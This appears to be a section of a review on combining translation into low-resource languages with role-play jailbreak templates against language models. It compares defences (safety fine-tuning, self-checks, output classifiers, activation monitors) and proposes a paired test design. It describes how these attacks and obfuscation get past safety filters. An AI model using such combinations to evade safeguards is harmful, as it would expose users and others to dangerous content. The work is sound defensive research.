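If translation and jailbreak templates exploit different gaps in safety training, training on safety examples in Swahili might not protect against a role-play script. Checking the finished answer could avoid this problem because it doesn't require detecting the translation or the template.

### Safety examples in ten languages

In 2023 Deng and colleagues tried to protect ChatGPT with a method they call Self-Defence, in which the model produces most of its own training data:

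1. The researchers supply a few English examples. Some pair a harmful request with a refusal and an explanation, and others pair an ordinary question with a helpful answer.
2. The model writes more examples of both kinds.
3. The model translates them into the other languages.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on the whole collection.

The training data consisted of 50 English pairs, 30% of them about harmful requests, and their translations into the nine other MultiJail languages, for 500 pairs in total. After training, the average unsafe rate in those nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95% for plain requests, but only from 80.92% to 60.00% for requests inside the English role-play template.

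The model therefore still gave harmful answers to three in five requests that used both methods. But how well the training worked against the combination again depends on the scale. The training removed 61% of the unsafe answers to plain requests and 26% of those to requests with the template. Measured by odds, it worked equally well on both, dividing the odds of an unsafe answer by about 2.8, although the combination had started from a much higher rate.

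The training also seems to have made the model better at resisting the template itself. Before training, the template had an unsafe rate of 72.06% in English. Removing only the extra risk from translation would therefore have left the combined rate at about 72%, but it fell to 60%.

The safety examples may not deserve the credit for this. Deng and colleagues repeated the training with different shares of safety examples and tested each version on 30 requests per language:

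| Share of safety examples | Safe answers, no template | Safe answers, with template | Average score on two general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

On requests that used the template, the version trained on no safety examples did slightly better than the one trained on 30% safety examples, the share in the main experiment. Both did much better than the original ChatGPT, which gave safe answers to about 18% of these requests. So most of the improvement in the main experiment may have come from further training on ordinary questions, which perhaps made the model less likely to follow an elaborate script. The safety examples did clearly help with plain requests.

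Larger shares of safety examples protected against the combination but made the model less useful. Its score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 40.0% to 23.3%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the safety examples taught the model to give short refusals with little explanation. However, adding safety examples also reduced the share of ordinary ones, which could have caused the loss instead.

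### Training and testing on the same questions

Li and colleagues report a much larger improvement for a 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. They chose 100 questions from their dataset, half of which had received unsafe answers in English, and used them in all nine of their languages. For the training examples, they kept the model's safe answers and replaced the rest with refusals. After training, the average unsafe rate fell from 60.8% to 2.3%. In Swahili it fell from 92.1% to zero.

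But this was an easy test. The model had trained in every language the test used. The 100 training questions also came from the same set of 365 used to evaluate it, and the researchers don't mention leaving those 100 out of the evaluation. A model can do well on such a test by memorizing which questions to refuse.

Li and colleagues also don't say whether the test used their jailbreak templates. It probably didn't, because the rates before training fit their description of the results for plain questions, where only this model was not safest in English. The 96.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about new languages and probably no evidence about templates.

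The fine-tuned model still answered general questions accurately, though more briefly. Those questions had nothing to do with security, so they could not test whether the model had started refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects. A stricter test would evaluate the model on some languages, templates and questions left out of its training. SeaLLM-v2 was much safer in Thai than in Swahili, which shows that training in one language doesn't always protect others.

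### Asking the model to check itself

Atil and colleagues tested a defence that requires no training. They added instructions, adapted from an earlier method called Self-Guard, that asked the model to verify its own response. The study gives the percentage by which this reduced each unsafe rate. For their rule-based template on the HarmBench requests, those percentages work out to the following changes:

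| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% before the check | 13.0% to 0.0% | 47.5% to 0.0% | 16.0% to 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% to 0.5% | 82.0% to 25.0% | 37.5% to 3.5% | 38.5% to 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% to 84.5% | 87.5% to 84.0% | 85.5% to 87.0% | 81.5% to 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0% to 97.5% | 85.5% to 79.0% | 72.5% to 54.5% | 58.0% to 34.0% |

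On Sonnet 4, the check stopped every unsafe answer in the three low-resource languages. This is the best evidence that one safeguard can cover the combination, because Sonnet 4 was also one of the models on which translation and the template reinforced each other most. The result also suggests that the model could detect the harm in Swahili when prompted to check for it.

On GPT-4o, the check worked well but left a large gap between languages. With the check, the unsafe rate in Bengali was still 25.0%, higher than the English rate without any check. Across the experiment, the unsafe rates before and after the check had a correlation of 0.88, so the least safe languages generally remained the least safe.

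Atil and colleagues conclude that the check helps stronger models most, including Llama 3.1 70B. It helped that model with plain requests and logical formulas, but against the rule-based template it had almost no effect in the low-resource languages and made the model much less safe in English. On Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the unsafe rate for plain English requests from 11.5% to 27.5%.

The researchers attribute this to weaker models being worse at following the instructions for the check. It may also be because the same model reads the template and performs the check, so a template that gets it to answer may also get it to judge the answer acceptable. A separate model that sees only the answer would not have this weakness. Both of the study's datasets contain only harmful requests, so the results don't show how often the check would block a harmless answer.

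### Filtering the answer

Atil and colleagues' second defence was a separate classifier that labels finished answers. It first converts an answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a small model that handles many languages. They trained the classifier only on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests, then tested it on other models and on both attacks. They tried 18 versions, and these are the best results for each kind of answer:

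| Answers tested | Share of unsafe answers caught | Share of flagged answers that were unsafe | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, the other five models | 89% | 55% | 0.68 |
| Logical formulas, all six models | 99% | 78% | 0.87 |
| Rule-based template, all six models | 89% | 89% | 0.89 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, and a perfect classifier would score 1. Atil and colleagues conclude that the classifier works well on jailbreaks that were not in its training data, but not on other models' answers to plain requests.

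Much of that contrast comes from how many answers were unsafe to begin with. The published unsafe rates average about 15% for the plain requests and 64% for the rule-based template. When most answers are unsafe, most flags will be right even if the classifier is poor. Flagging every answer would score about 0.78 for the template but only 0.26 for the plain requests.

A fairer measure is the share of safe answers the classifier wrongly flagged, which was roughly 13% for plain requests and 20% for the template. These are estimates because the classifier also treated invalid responses as unsafe, and the study doesn't report how many there were. The classifier caught 89% of the unsafe answers in both cases, so the template made harm neither harder nor easier to detect.

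An output check can cover the combination because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful material. Instructions for a fraud are much the same whether the request was in English or Telugu, with or without a role-play script, so the classifier doesn't need to translate the request or recognize the template. If it missed 11% of unsafe answers whatever the attack, it would cut Sonnet 4's 47.5% unsafe rate in Swahili to about 5%.

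However, the classifier has to understand the answer, which may also be in a low-resource language. Translating it into English first is an option, but Atil and colleagues found in preliminary tests that their GPT-4o judge was more accurate without translation. The gap between the classifier's best and worst languages also varied a lot from version to version. The Swahili results are less certain because there was no Swahili annotator.

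A template can also require the answer to take a different form, such as a story or code. In most cases, the attacks in the study made safe and unsafe answers more similar, which should make them harder to separate. Timm and colleagues warn that obfuscation can often defeat filters that read only text, and recommend using these filters as one layer among several. They also suggest monitoring the model's reasoning, which may reveal that it is complying even if the visible answer is encoded or translated.

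Another layer they recommend is a monitor that reads the model's activations, but its effectiveness could also depend on language. Aziz and colleagues found that the internal signal of harm was weaker in low-resource languages, so a monitor with a threshold set for English might miss some harmful requests in Yoruba. Developers would need to set and test the threshold in each language.

Data for training such detectors is scarce. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that most languages lack conversations labelled by attack technique. They collected 1,364 adversarial conversations, mostly in Italian, and labelled combinations of techniques as well as single ones. Italian is a high-resource language, and a similar collection in isiXhosa would be harder to make.

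### What current tests leave out

Many evaluations apply translation and role play separately. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey et al., January 2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning small open models on harmless tasks such as mathematics, to see how much each weakened the models' safeguards. It tested the models with five jailbreaks, including role play and translation into Zulu, but used only one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average unsafe rate was between 6.8% and 12.4%, depending on the method and task.

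Testing each technique separately can miss a serious weakness, as it would have with Sonnet 4 in Swahili. The design also can't show whether fine-tuning weakens resistance to the combination faster than it weakens resistance to each technique alone.

Published results for current models have the same gap. *Section 8* summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's report on how it tested the model). It describes tests of single harmful requests in seven languages, which found minimal differences between the languages. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and performed about the same as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

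OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyberattack jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview also cites internal and external jailbreak testing. Its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify content, covers multilingual performance and jailbreaks in separate sections. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation, compares Google's Gemini 3 Pro with six other models and also ranks them separately on adversarial and multilingual tests.

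None of these figures measures how often models respond unsafely when a jailbreak template is used with a low-resource language. Developers may test this combination without publishing the results.

In the *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm and colleagues define a composite attack as two or more techniques used together, and recommend that developers test composites as well as single jailbreaks. They allowed at most one change to the text, such as a translation or an encoding, in each random combination because prompts with several tended to become unintelligible.

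The lack of universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that layered safeguards can cover many combinations at once. But jailbreaks that work on no more than 75% of the requests in a field could still exist, and the fields tested were weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have put the most work into safeguards. The leaderboard also averages each technique's effect across many combinations, so it doesn't show whether translation made a particular persona prompt more effective.

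### A test of pairs

A developer can find the most important interactions without testing every combination. Suppose a test covers English, five low-resource languages and five types of template. If an attacker can use any number of the templates at once, including none, there are 32 sets of templates and 192 conditions across the six languages. Testing 50 requests in each condition would produce 9,600 answers per model.

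Limiting each prompt to at most one template reduces this to 36 conditions and 1,800 answers. The conditions are plain English, five translations, five templates in English, and all 25 pairs of a low-resource language and a template. Each pair has its own four-condition comparison. A developer who tests languages and templates separately already runs 11 of these conditions and would need to add only the 25 pairs.

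Fifty requests are enough to find large interactions but not small ones. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points for an unsafe rate near 50% and 8 points for one near 10%. A jump like Sonnet 4's in Swahili would be large enough to notice. With 25 pairs, though, a few may look dangerous by chance, so the developer should retest the most suspicious ones on new requests.

Timm and colleagues use a similar process to save money. They first try each combination on eight requests per field, and continue only if it works on at least half of them. They then test the remaining combinations on 24 new requests per field, and use the full set of 72 only for those that again work on at least half. This is a good way to find reliable attacks, but it would usually discard a pair that raised the unsafe rate from zero to 30%. To find interactions, the first round should instead keep any pair whose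 unsafe rate is well above the sum of the rates for its two parts.

The second round can also include the checks that take more work, such as corrected translations, translated templates and matching harmless requests, which would show whether the safeguard blocks too much.

To evaluate a safeguard, the developer would run the 36 conditions with and without it, which doubles the number of answers to 3,600. If the safeguard involves training, the developer should leave at least one language and one template out of the training data. Combining the two would then be the hardest test, because the model would have no safety examples for either.
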